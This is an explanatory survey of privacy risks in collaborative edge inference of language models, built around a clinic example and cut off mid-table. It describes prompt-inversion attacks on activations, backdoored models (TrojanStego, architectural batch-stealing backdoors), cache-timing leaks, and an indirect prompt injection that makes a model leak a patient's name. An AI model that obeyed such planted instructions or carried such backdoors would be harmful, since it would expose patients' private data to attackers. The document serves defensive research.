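# Protecting Sensitive Data from Compromised Language Models in Collaborative Edge Inference

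## How devices share inference and what each one sees

Collaborative edge inference runs a language model across several machines, such as a tablet, a server in the same building and a machine in a distant data centre. Inference means using a trained model to produce an answer from a prompt. Each machine that does part of this work is a participant, and the participant that holds the user's prompt is the client. The user trusts the client, but the other participants may belong to strangers or be under an attacker's influence. What they can learn about the prompt depends first on the data they receive.

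Devices share inference mainly because a large model needs more memory than one device may have. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, must sit in memory while the model runs. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at roughly 140 GB in 16-bit precision, more than a data-centre processor with 80 GB can hold. Smartphones have 6 to 12 GB, according to *EdgeShard* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). Rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks a model of this size to 35 GB, with some loss of accuracy, but that is still too large for a phone. Models small enough for a phone do worse on complex tasks, as *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out, and rules in healthcare and finance can forbid sending sensitive data off the device. Shared inference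 is attractive because it lets the client use other machines' memory and, in some designs, keep the text on its own device.

Consider a clinic where a nurse types a question into a tablet:

> Patient **Marta Lindqvist** takes **sertraline**. May she take **ibuprofen**?

The words in bold are sensitive. The name identifies a person, and seeing it beside sertraline, an antidepressant, suggests that she is being treated for depression or anxiety. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, reveals little alone but adds to what an outsider knows about her. The clinic can remove the name without affecting the answer, but it cannot simply delete the drugs before asking for help, because the answer depends on knowing that she takes both, which raises the risk of bleeding.

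### Three ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of vectors, one for each piece of text, and passes a changed list to the next layer. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. One way to share a model is to cut the stack into runs of consecutive layers and give each run to a different participant. A split point is the last layer a participant runs before sending the activations to the next participant. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that inference shared between a device and a cloud server is a chain of two participants.

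*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) builds much longer chains from volunteers' graphics cards. Its test model, BLOOM-176B, takes up 352 GB in 16-bit precision, which would require 44 cards of 8 GB each, or 22 with 8-bit weights. On 14 real servers across Europe and North America, Petals generated a little under one token per second. The client measures the delay to nearby servers and picks the fastest chain, so speed determines which servers receive the activations. If a server drops out, the client sends all its earlier inputs for that stretch of layers to a replacement, and one more stranger then holds data from the whole session. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a separate network.

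EdgeShard applies the same idea to small computers on a local network, together with a cloud server. Its planner measures how fast each device runs each layer, then searches for the division of layers with the lowest delay. To protect privacy, the first layer must stay on the device that holds the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama2-70B on a testbed of 15 devices at about three seconds per token. A single device ran out of memory, as did a device paired with the cloud server.

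Engineers can also split each layer across the devices, so that every device computes part of every layer. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports that this takes about 2L exchanges per generated token for a model with L layers. Splitting the model between layers takes one transfer at each boundary, so it is better suited to slow wireless links.

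In a different arrangement, every participant runs a complete model and the models exchange messages. The tablet's small model might answer easy questions itself and pass hard ones to a large model in the cloud. Yuan and colleagues describe this as practical because the models need not share an architecture, and one of them can be a commercial service that accepts only text. For the clinic this is the most exposed arrangement, because user data crosses the link as plaintext, or readable text. The exposure also tends to grow, because when a conversation moves from one model to another, the earlier dialogue has to move with it. In a debate among N models over T rounds, each model sends messages to all the others and the messages lengthen as they include earlier exchanges, so total traffic can grow with N²T². A patient's name in the opening message can travel in every copy. *Toward Edge General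 Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case close to the clinic's, in which a pool of models that included GPT-4 and Llama variants jointly drafted care plans for elderly people.

Sometimes no participant has all the relevant text. The tablet may hold the question, a hospital server the patient's record and a pharmacy the list of dispensed drugs. *Federated Attention* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation that relies on attention, the step in which a layer relates tokens to one another. The layer turns each token's vector into query, key and value vectors. It then compares each query with the keys and mixes the values in proportion to the match. With these vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d as their width, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where softmax turns the match scores into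 proportions that sum to one.

In Federated Attention, each participant runs its own text through the model's layers and attends only to its own tokens, except at every H-th layer, where all participants exchange their keys and values and each attends to everyone's. The participant that posed the question then generates the answer. A larger H means fewer exchanges, but the result differs more from what the model would compute with all the text in one place. The hospital sends every other participant the keys and values computed from its record's tokens, but never the text itself.

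### One prompt, step by step

When the clinic asks a layer-split model a question, the tablet runs the first layers and a cloud server runs the rest. This example uses the design in *DySCo* (Xu, Maliakel and colleagues, 2026) because the paper lists every message the two machines exchange.

The tablet first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A surname or drug name often becomes several tokens. Suppose the question has 20 tokens. Their numbers are effectively plaintext, since anyone with the vocabulary can turn them back into words.

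The tablet then looks up each token number in a large embedding table and takes out the corresponding row, a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. This step also hides almost nothing, because each token has its own row and, in an open model, the table is public. In Petals, the client sends these vectors to the first server, and Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever runs the first layers can recover the tokens.

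The tablet then passes the embeddings through its own layers. Attention mixes information between positions, so the vector at "sertraline" also reflects the name before it. At the split point, the tablet sends the activation to the server. Each token's vector holds 4,096 16-bit numbers and takes up 8 KiB, and the whole question takes up 160 KiB. The tablet also sends position numbers and an attention mask. The server can determine the question's exact length in tokens by counting the vectors.

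The server runs the remaining layers and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token and sends that token's number to the tablet. The tablet embeds the new token, runs it through its own layers and sends the server a single 8 KiB vector. This repeats until the answer is complete.

Both machines store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In DySCo, each machine keeps the cache for its own layers and does not send any of it in normal operation.

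| Stage | On the tablet | Across the link | On the cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | Text, token numbers, embeddings, activations of the first layers | One vector per token, with positions and mask | Activations from the split point onward |
| Storing state | Keys and values of the first layers | Nothing | Keys and values of the later layers |
| Choosing the next token | The chosen token | The token's number | Scores for the whole vocabulary and the chosen token |
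| Continuing the answer | Question and answer as text | One vector up, one token number down | The answer as text, the question as activations |

Other systems do move the cache between devices. In *Coordinated Networking for On-Device Agent-Augmented Real-Time Communication* (2026), one device reads a long document in advance and streams the resulting cache to a second device, which generates the answer. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the cache takes 36 KB per token, or 288 MB for an 8,000-token context. The second device then holds keys and values for the entire document, including any parts unrelated to the question.

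### Who gets to read the answer

The last row of the table shows a leak that requires no attack. The server never receives the question as text, but it writes the answer. If the answer begins "Sertraline and ibuprofen together increase the risk of bleeding", the server has both drug names in plain text. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a server can reconstruct prompts, and concentrates on the user's own tokens because the server generates all the later ones itself. That is a reasonable way to isolate the reconstruction problem, but in the clinic the answer overlaps with the question, so a design that protects only the question can still reveal some of its contents.

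*RAC* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part split to address this. The client runs the first and last layers, and the cloud runs only the middle ones. The next-token scores and the choice of token therefore stay on the client, and the cloud handles only activations. This increases traffic, because the cloud must return a full vector for every token, 8 KiB at the width assumed above, where DySCo returns a single number. The split also keeps the answer from the server only if the server lacks the weights of the client's last layers. With those weights, it can run the layers itself on the activation it has just computed and read off the likely answer.

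Choosing the token on the client does not hide the answer from the cloud if the client then sends that token to the cloud. In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the client and cloud each compute part of the scores, and the client adds the parts together and samples the token. To save time, the client also guesses several tokens ahead. It sends the sampled token and the guesses to the cloud, which checks the guesses with the large model, so the cloud still receives the answer as tokens.

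### Why an encrypted link does not help here

All of these systems can and should encrypt their network traffic. The design just described uses AES-GCM, a standard method that keeps data secret in transit and detects tampering, so someone who taps the clinic's wireless network gets only scrambled bytes. But the receiving server has the key, and it must decrypt the activation before multiplying it by its weights. Li and colleagues write that the encryption "does not prevent the authorized cloud from observing decrypted tensors". In a chain of ten servers, each one decrypts what it receives, computes, and encrypts the result for the next, so all ten have access to decrypted data. Where models exchange messages, decryption reveals the nurse's sentence itself.

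### Notation

The prompt is x = (x₁, …, xₛ), a sequence of s tokens. The embedding E turns it into a table with s rows and h columns, where h is the width of the vectors. F stands for the client-side layers, those that run before the split point. The activation that the next participant receives is then

A = F(E(x)).

For the clinic, A has 20 rows of 4,096 numbers. In a longer chain, participant i receives the output of all the layers before its own, and F stands for the composition Fᵢ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ F₁. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so row j of A depends only on tokens 1 to j. The row for "sertraline" depends on the patient's name but not on "ibuprofen", which comes later. A isn't readable as text, but an attacker who knows E and F can often recover x from it.

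How well an attacker knows F depends partly on whether the client has customised the model. A clinic might adapt a public model to its own style of notes, and the usual way to do this with little computation is low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA. Training leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction, so the layer uses W + θ_Bθ_A. If W is d × k, then θ_B is d × r and θ_A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters, against almost 16.8 million in W. In the setting that Qu and colleagues analyse, the client gives each participant only the corrections for its own layers. A server in the middle of the chain then knows the public weights of every earlier layer but not the corrections, so it knows F only approximately.

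## What it means for a component to be compromised

A component of a shared system counts as compromised if an attacker influences its host, its weights or its instructions. The host is the machine that runs the model or some of its layers, and an attacker can control the machine or tamper with the model without doing both. An attacker who controls neither can sometimes steer an intact model by planting instructions in the text it receives. What the attacker can learn and how the data gets out depend on which of these the attacker influences.

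### Four kinds of compromise

| Compromise | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Channel for taking data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious host | Everything in the machine's memory | Nothing | The host's own network connection |
| Malicious host | Everything in the machine's memory | The results the host passes on, and their timing | The host's own network connection |
| Tampered model | Only outputs that reach the attacker | How the model turns inputs into outputs | Those same outputs |
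| Steered model | Only outputs and requests that reach the attacker | What the model does with one particular input | Tools, messages or answers that reach the attacker |

A curious host, usually called honest-but-curious, runs its layers correctly but keeps a copy of what it processes and tries to learn from it. Its memory holds activations and the KV cache, and also plain text if it runs a whole model or picks the answer's tokens. The client gets the right answer at the usual speed, so it has no sign that anything is wrong. Qu and colleagues assume an attacker who silently records activations during the session and reconstructs the prompt later, offline, with as much computing power as needed.

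A malicious host may also depart from the protocol. It could delay its work, or manipulate the generated text by altering the activations it sends on. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the same sabotage in training that splits a model by layers. Its defence looks for anomalies by tracking running averages of the activations and gradients at each stage. It achieves F1 scores above 90%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Altered results can also expose private data. In the clinic, a server that picks the answer's tokens could write a reply asking for the patient's date of birth, and the nurse might well supply it.

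Checking a host's results does not stop it from reading the data it processes. In *VeriLLM* (2025), other participants check the work of the hosts that ran the model, using about 1% of the computation that the inference took. A host that computes correctly but keeps a copy of all the data would pass every check.

A component can run a tampered model on an uncompromised host. In this case, an attacker altered the weights or architecture before the component's owner installed the model, and may have distributed it as an attractive free download. Weights can't connect to a network themselves, so the attacker needs to receive something the model produces.

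*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle et al., 2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each to encode a secret contained in the prompt in their choice of words. Every token has a number in the vocabulary, and even numbers stand for 0 and odd numbers for 1. The first 32 tokens of an answer can therefore carry 32 bits, enough for four letters, which anyone who knows the scheme can read. When the secrets were new but the prompts were familiar from training, the better model got all 32 bits right 87% of the time. On unfamiliar prompts this fell to 56%, although 97% of the individual bits were still correct.

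The hidden message leaves traces, such as odd spellings and capitals. These helped annotators who knew that some outputs came from a tampered model to classify about 80% of single outputs correctly. A nurse with no reason to be suspicious would probably do worse. But the secrets in this experiment were four-letter strings that the prompt labelled as keys. At the same rate, "Lindqvist" would take 72 tokens to encode, and the model would first have to pick the name out of the question.

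An attacker can also tamper with the architecture, the sequence of operations that uses the weights. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) adds a handful of operations that copy data from one position in the batch to another when a prompt starts with a particular marker. An attacker who sends a request containing the marker then receives the answer meant for another user in the same batch. This works every time the marker triggers it. Getting the other user's question is less certain, because the added operations have to push the activations in a direction that makes the model repeat the question before answering. The server works correctly throughout, and the attacker needs no more access to it than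 any other customer has.

Such leaks can also arise by accident. Küchler and colleagues found more than 200 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which one user's input could influence another's result. The cause was a method of rounding numbers that depends on the whole batch.

A steered model acts on instructions hidden in its input, though the model itself is sound and its host may be too. Language models receive instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between the two. Suppose the clinic's model looks up drug interactions on the web, and one page tells it to put the patient's full name in its next request to that site. If the model obeys, the request gives the name to the page's author, who cannot see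 the conversation. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues cite an early benchmark in which such attacks succeeded 24% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4; the rate for current models will differ. If the model has no tools and only the nurse reads its answers, the planted instruction can spoil the answer but cannot directly send the name anywhere.

### Collusion

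Any of these compromises can affect one participant or several. Participants collude when they pool what they see or coordinate their actions. Collusion does not require an agreement, because an attacker who breaks into two servers gains the same advantage as two operators who conspire. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion among the known risks of linking models from different organisations, along with groups that form without vetting their members.

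How much an attacker gains from compromising a second participant depends on the system. In a chain of servers running an open model, the gain may be small, because an attacker who has the activation that reached the third server and knows the weights in between can calculate the one that reaches the fifth. A second server helps more if it runs the last layers, because the attacker then sees the answer, or if the client has customised the model, because the two servers can combine the corrections they were given. Qu and colleagues study a single compromised participant because that attacker has less information and therefore the hardest task.

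Collusion does far more damage when the protection depends on dividing the data. If one server holds a patient's name and another holds the prescriptions, the patient's privacy is protected only as long as the servers don't combine their data. Collusion can also defeat checks on results. VeriLLM relies on most participants across the network being honest, and enough dishonest ones could vouch for each other's results.

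### Routes to plaintext

An attacker who has compromised a component still needs to obtain readable text, and can do so in five ways. One attack may use several of them.

1. **Being handed it.** A participant that runs a whole model receives the question as text, and a server that picks the answer's tokens can read the answer.
2. **Inferring it from activations.** Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Hidden*, recovered up to 99% of the text tokens from the activations of models that take both images and text.
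3. **Reading stored state.** KV caches, logs and saved conversations can outlast the request that created them. A shared cache can also leak to someone who cannot open it, because a request that begins with text already in the cache gets a faster response. Another customer can use the delay to test guesses. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 that detected caching at eight of them, seven of which shared the cache between users.
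4. **Asking another model.** A compromised model without access to a patient's record may be able to request it from a model that has access. Liu and colleagues describe how one model's compromised output can become a malicious input to the next.
5. **Encoding it in an output.** The model hides the data in text that looks ordinary, as in TrojanStego, and the attacker decodes it elsewhere.

Closing one route can leave the others open. Noise in the activations, for example, does nothing to protect saved conversations.

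### Four hard cases

The first case is a tampered model inside a sound enclave. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system. This protects the data from a curious host, but not from a tampered model that is inside the enclave with it. Attestation, a signed hardware report of which code the enclave is running, does not solve this problem either. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), it lets outsiders verify that specific code is running in a genuine enclave. If the client has unknowingly approved a tampered version, the report will only confirm that this version is running.

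This component is compromised, and whether it leaks data depends on who receives its outputs. If only the nurse reads the answer, the hidden bits don't reach anyone who can decode them. Even with the enclave working as designed, the data can leak if the attacker's requests share a batch with hers, or if the answer ends up in a letter that the attacker can read.

The same tampered model is less of a threat when it runs on encrypted inputs. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, and only the client has the key to the result. The model may still encode the patient's name in the pattern of its answer, but the server cannot read that answer. The component is still compromised and its answers may be wrong, but the prompt stays secret as long as nothing derived from the decrypted answer reaches the attacker. The nurse could break that condition by pasting the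 answer into an email, as could a client program that returns each chosen token unencrypted to save time. This conclusion is based on the encryption's guarantees rather than an experiment with a tampered model.

A component is also compromised if its host's operator is spying, even if the model itself would pass every test. The model may refuse all requests to reveal patient details, but the operator can read the host's memory directly. That memory may contain text or only activations, depending on which part of the inference the component runs.

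In the last case, two hosts have the same owner. Suppose the clinic replaces each patient's name with a code before sending questions to one server, and keeps the list of codes and names on another. Neither server alone holds enough information to connect Marta Lindqvist to sertraline. If one company runs both, an employee or intruder with access to the two machines can match the list to the questions. Shared ownership does not by itself make either host compromised, and the company may be trustworthy. But an assessment of the protection should treat the two hosts as one participant with access to all the data on both. Splitting the data between them protects against someone who breaks into only one machine, but not against the company.

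### What published studies assume

Studies of prompt reconstruction usually assume one honest-but-curious participant with white-box knowledge, meaning that it knows the model's weights. Qu and colleagues make this their main setting. Jin and colleagues assume a cloud server that alters nothing and knows the weights of all the client-side layers. *PrivTune* (2025) assumes much the same of a cloud provider that helps users fine-tune a model.

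White-box knowledge is a realistic assumption for open-weight models. A participant must have the weights of its own layers to run them, and a company that keeps its model secret has little reason to give those weights to strangers. Shared inference among strangers therefore mostly uses models that anyone can download. An attacker can download the client's layers too, run them on any text, and compare the result with the activation it received. Qu and colleagues argue that this setting covers most real uses, because open models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek have come close to proprietary ones. They also test a grey-box attacker, who lacks the client's corrections to other participants' layers.

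Attack findings that assume a single curious participant carry over to stronger attackers, because an attacker who can alter results or control a second participant can recover the prompt at least as well as one who only watches. A defence that holds under the same assumption may fail against a stronger attacker. Protecting against malicious participants also adds more overhead, so a defence's measured speed may apply only to the weaker attacker.

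Other branches of research study the remaining compromises, but each assumes a different attacker. Zhou and colleagues find that work on encrypted inference assumes a curious provider, while work on prompt injection assumes a malicious outsider and a harmless user. A real attack can involve several kinds of attacker. Zhou and colleagues sketch an application in which a web page plants instructions, the model sends its context to the attacker, another customer recovers the application's own instructions from cache timing, and a reseller secretly swaps in a cheaper model. A defence tested against only one of these steps gives little assurance about the whole system.

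The usual assumptions also leave out attacks that start with the organisation's own staff and tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, attackers who had compromised an engineer's computer at the cryptocurrency exchange used it and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' systems. The client in a shared system can be compromised in the same way, and an attacker who controls the clinic's tablet can read the nurse's question before any protection applies.

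## Recovering a prompt from activations and stored state

The clinic's cloud server receives the nurse's question as 20 rows of 4,096 numbers rather than as text. A server operator who has a copy of the layers that run on the tablet can usually work out the question from those numbers, often word for word. Researchers call this prompt inversion. It is possible because different prompts produce different activations. Each row depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, which keeps the computation manageable.

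### Why activations determine the prompt

To recover a prompt, an attacker only needs different prompts to produce different activations. A prompt is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so only finitely many prompts of a given length exist, and their embeddings are isolated points in a space of thousands of dimensions. These points can remain distinct after passing through the model's layers, even though many inputs would lead to the same output if the input could be any list of vectors. Normalisation gives almost the same result for vectors that differ only in length, and attention averages many vectors into one.

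*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, different prompts produce different activations at the prompt's last token. This activation is written r(x; θ), where x is the prompt and θ is the model's weights.

The argument starts from the premise that every operation in the model is real-analytic, meaning that around any point a power series gives its exact value. This is true of matrix multiplication, softmax, the usual normalisation and smooth activation functions. Now take two different prompts, x and x′, and measure how far apart their activations are:

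h(θ) = ‖r(x; θ) − r(x′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide for exactly those weights at which h is zero. Because h is also analytic, either it is zero for all weights or its zeros form a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, we need only one choice of weights that gives the prompts different last activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can choose weights that switch off the layers, so that the last activation is that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ earlier, we can choose weights that make an attention head copy the first differing token into the last position. Either choice separates the prompts, so collisions occur only on a set of measure zero.

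The next premise is that the weights come from a continuous distribution. Developers start training from random weights, and a Gaussian or uniform distribution has zero probability of hitting a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that training preserves this property, because a step of gradient descent with a step size between 0 and 1 cannot collapse a region of weight space that has volume onto a set that has none. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps. Since the number of prompts up to the model's maximum length is finite, the result covers all pairs of prompts at once. A map with no collisions is called injective.

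The theorem guarantees that activations differ, but not by how much. Two activations might differ only in the twentieth decimal place, which a computer would round away. A developer could also create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and program code, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no two activations closer than their threshold of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 after the last layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models and again found no collisions.

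### Matching one token at a time

An attacker who knows that only one prompt fits still has to find it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token prompts. Three further conditions make the search manageable.

Attention must be causal, so that no row depends on later tokens. The attacker must know the weights of the earlier layers, F, to compute the activation each guess would produce. Any noise in the observed activation must be small compared with the distance between the activations of competing guesses.

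Suppose the vocabulary has four words: "Marta", "takes", "sertraline" and "ibuprofen". The nurse's tablet sends the activation for "Marta takes sertraline", which has three rows. The attacker runs each of the four words through F and compares the results with the first row. Only "Marta" matches. The attacker then keeps "Marta", tries each of the four words after it, and compares the results with the second row. The table shows the whole search, with invented distances.

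| Row | Words already recovered | Distance of each guess from the observed row | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Marta 0, takes 2.2, sertraline 1.9, ibuprofen 1.8 | Marta |
| 2 | Marta | Marta 2.3, takes 0, sertraline 2.0, ibuprofen 2.1 | takes |
| 3 | Marta takes | Marta 2.4, takes 2.1, sertraline 0, ibuprofen 0.6 | sertraline |

This takes at most 4 × 3 = 12 trials, whereas trying every three-word sequence could take 4³ = 64. In general, the worst case is the vocabulary size times the prompt length. For the clinic's 20-token question and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 2.56 million trials instead of about 10¹⁰².

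The third row of the table also shows how much noise the method tolerates. Suppose "sertraline" and "ibuprofen" are the closest pair of guesses at that step, 0.6 apart. If noise moves the observed row by less than 0.3, the row is still nearest to the right word. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in general, recovery succeeds if the noise at every position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest guesses. Larger noise does not necessarily stop the attacker, because it causes an error only if it moves the row towards a wrong guess, and in thousands of dimensions random noise mostly moves it in other directions.

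The SipIt algorithm speeds up the search for a prompt by using gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds each on average, compared with about 65 minutes for trying tokens in random order. On Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered every token of the 10-token test prompts after trying about 270 tokens, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary, at each position.

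One in ten of the GPT-2 prompts was a string of random tokens, and SipIt recovered those too. SipIt compares numbers rather than relying on what people usually write, so it finds a random string as reliably as a common phrase. This matters for the clinic because an attack that relied on common wording would do badly on an unusual surname or a patient number.

The worst-case figure is a number of trials, not a computing time. Each trial runs the whole recovered beginning of the prompt through the layers again, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Fan and Wang calculate that the total computation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. SipIt also needs the activation at every position. A server in a layer chain receives all of these activations, but someone who obtained only the last row would find recovery harder. The theorem implies that the last row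 identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method of recovering the prompt from that row to future work.

### Solving for the whole prompt at once

An attacker can also search for all the tokens together by treating the prompt's embeddings as numbers that can vary freely. The attacker starts with arbitrary embeddings v, runs them through F, measures the difference between the output and the observed activation A, and adjusts v step by step to reduce that difference. The attacker then replaces each vector in v with the token whose embedding is nearest.

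Qu and colleagues found that this simple version worked poorly on large models. Many lists of vectors produce almost the right activation without being near the embedding of any real text, and the search tends to settle on one of them. This does not contradict the injectivity theorem, which applies only to real prompts. Their attack has two stages, and the first keeps the search close to real tokens by adding a penalty:

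minimise ‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

The first term measures the mismatch with the observed activation. The second adds up how far each vector vᵢ is from the nearest token embedding E(t), and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The second stage, discretisation, turns the vectors into tokens. Each vector vᵢ is only approximately right, so the token with the closest embedding is often wrong. The attacker therefore works from left to right, shortlisting for each position the ten tokens whose embeddings are closest to vᵢ and ten that a smaller language model predicts are likely to come next. The attacker runs each candidate through F after the tokens already recovered, and keeps the one whose output best matches the observed row. The matching works as in the four-word example, but with at most 20 candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. The language model's suggestions help mainly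 with punctuation and words such as "of", whose embeddings are easy to confuse with others.

Qu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-65B, with its 80 layers divided among four participants. The attacker was the last of the four, so the activation it received had already passed through 60 layers. On 150 airline reviews, the attack put the right token in the right place 88.4% of the time. The best of three earlier methods reached 22.8%. That earlier method trains a model to generate the text from an activation, and its output drifts from the target as the text gets longer. With neither of its two stages, the penalty and the matching, the new attack's accuracy was 38.5%. Adding only the penalty raised it to 54.9%, and adding only the matching raised it to 65.1%.

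The attack recovered about 66% of named entities with every token correct, which is a more telling figure for someone worried about names. This is roughly the rate expected if an average name had three tokens, each with an independent 88.4% chance of being correct. The other third are not necessarily safe, since a partly wrong name such as "Marta Lindquist" would still identify the patient. In one published example, the flight number JP650 came back as "pp250" and 28th August as "8th August", but Istanbul was still legible. Nearly all the errors in that example were in the opening sentence of the review.

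The attack also recovered more than 90% of tokens correctly in both medical records and court cases. All the experiments were simulations, so they show what a participant could do with recorded activations, not that anyone has done it on a public network. Before publishing, Qu and colleagues notified the developers of Petals, the volunteer network described earlier.

Fan and Wang later showed that a simpler attack, ActInv, can be enough. It starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, adjusts them all together for 2,000 steps, and then picks the nearest token at each position. It uses no penalty or helper model. It measures the mismatch by comparing the directions of the activation vectors, ignoring their lengths.

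The main test used six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and four Falcon3 models, with 1 to 10 billion. The client ran the first five layers of each model. One of the two sets of prompts came from conversations between patients and doctors, with an average length of 112 tokens. On these prompts, ActInv recovered more than 98% of the tokens for every Qwen3 model. The lowest recovery rate was 92%, for the smallest Falcon3 model, and recovery generally improved with size in that family. Switching to a larger model would therefore probably not give a clinic more privacy.

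Fan and Wang also ran several attacks on the same model, Qwen3-8B, again with five layers on the client. They scored each attack by averaging the share of recovered tokens that were right and the share of original tokens that were recovered. ActInv scored 99.5% and the two-stage attack of Qu and colleagues scored 98.5%, both in under ten minutes per prompt on a single consumer graphics card. On prompts cut to a tenth of their length, SipIt and ActInv both scored 99.7%, but SipIt took about five minutes and ActInv less than one. All of these times are short enough to be practical for an attacker who can work offline.

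### Attackers who do not know the earlier layers

All these attacks use the weights of F. A client that has customised its layers may keep their weights private. An attacker can then either estimate those weights or learn from examples how activations correspond to tokens.

Qu and colleagues tried the first option with the grey-box attacker, who lacks the LoRA corrections to other participants' layers. The attacker first assumes the corrections are zero and recovers a rough version of the prompt, then holds that prompt fixed and adjusts the corrections to reduce the mismatch with the observed activation. The attacker repeats these two steps five times. On Guanaco-65B, a chatbot built from Llama with LoRA, the attack recovered 85.4% of tokens, only three percentage points fewer than with full knowledge of the plain Llama model. On a 30-billion-parameter medical model, it recovered 90.5%.

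Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, had much less success with a related approach. They trained a copy of Llama-3 to imitate the activations of two models derived from it, one of them medical, and then ran their attack on the copy. On mental-health questions, the score for matched tokens was at most about 43%, compared with 90% or more on Llama-3 itself. One likely reason is that their attacker trained a single imitation on general text and left it unchanged, whereas Qu's attacker fits the missing corrections to each recorded prompt. Their target models had also been retrained more extensively. Customisation can therefore make inversion harder, but the low score in this attack does not show that customised layers are safe against Qu's.

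The second option needs no weights. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) considers an attacker who runs a server in the chain and also joins as an ordinary client. The attacker sends in prompts and observes the activations that arrive at the server to collect pairs of known tokens and activation rows.

Each row of activations depends mostly on its own token. In one experiment, two sentences that were identical except that one mentioned a dog and the other a cat were run through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2. After the first layer, the activations differed greatly at that word and only slightly at the words after it. Rows for the same token therefore form a cluster, whatever came before. An attacker can recover a prompt by training a small classifier to identify which cluster each row belongs to. The classifier treats each row separately,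 so a mistake in one word does not spread to the next.

With unlimited queries and text similar to the victim's, the attacker recovered more than 90% of tokens at every layer of every model tested. Text of a different kind is less useful because it lacks some of the victim's vocabulary. A classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens from Wikipedia text after GPT-2's later layers, but only 61% from a set of questions, where about a quarter of the tokens were absent from its training text. The attacker can close most of this gap by sending random strings that end in the missing tokens, but this takes about 30 times as many queries. On prompts with planted personal details such as names and dates, a classifier trained this way recovered 97% of tokens after one layer of Phi-3.5 and 81% after all 32.

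Luo and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no sample text and can send only about one query token per vocabulary entry. The attacker still recovered more than half the tokens in the early layers, but failed in the later ones, where the clusters spread out and overlap. Limiting queries therefore offers some protection, although an attacker could get around the limit by opening several accounts.

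The classifier scored only 43% in Fan and Wang's comparison. The amount of training data may explain the difference, because Luo's own results drop sharply when there are few queries.

Allowing only the clinic's own tablets to use its customised layers may not stop this attack. In the two-part design described earlier, the server picks each token of the answer and then receives that token's activation from the tablet, so each token gives the server a labelled example without a query. These examples also come from the clinic's own subject matter. This follows from the order of the messages, but none of these studies tested it. The three-part split does not give the server such pairs, because the client picks the tokens.

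### Whether a deeper split protects

The tablet could run more layers before sending an activation, but the theory gives little reason to expect this to protect the prompt, because different prompts have different activations at every depth. In practice, most attacks are less accurate on activations from deeper layers, and the table shows by how much. The studies measured success differently, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

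| Study | Model | Attacker knows the earlier layers | Layers before the attacker | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
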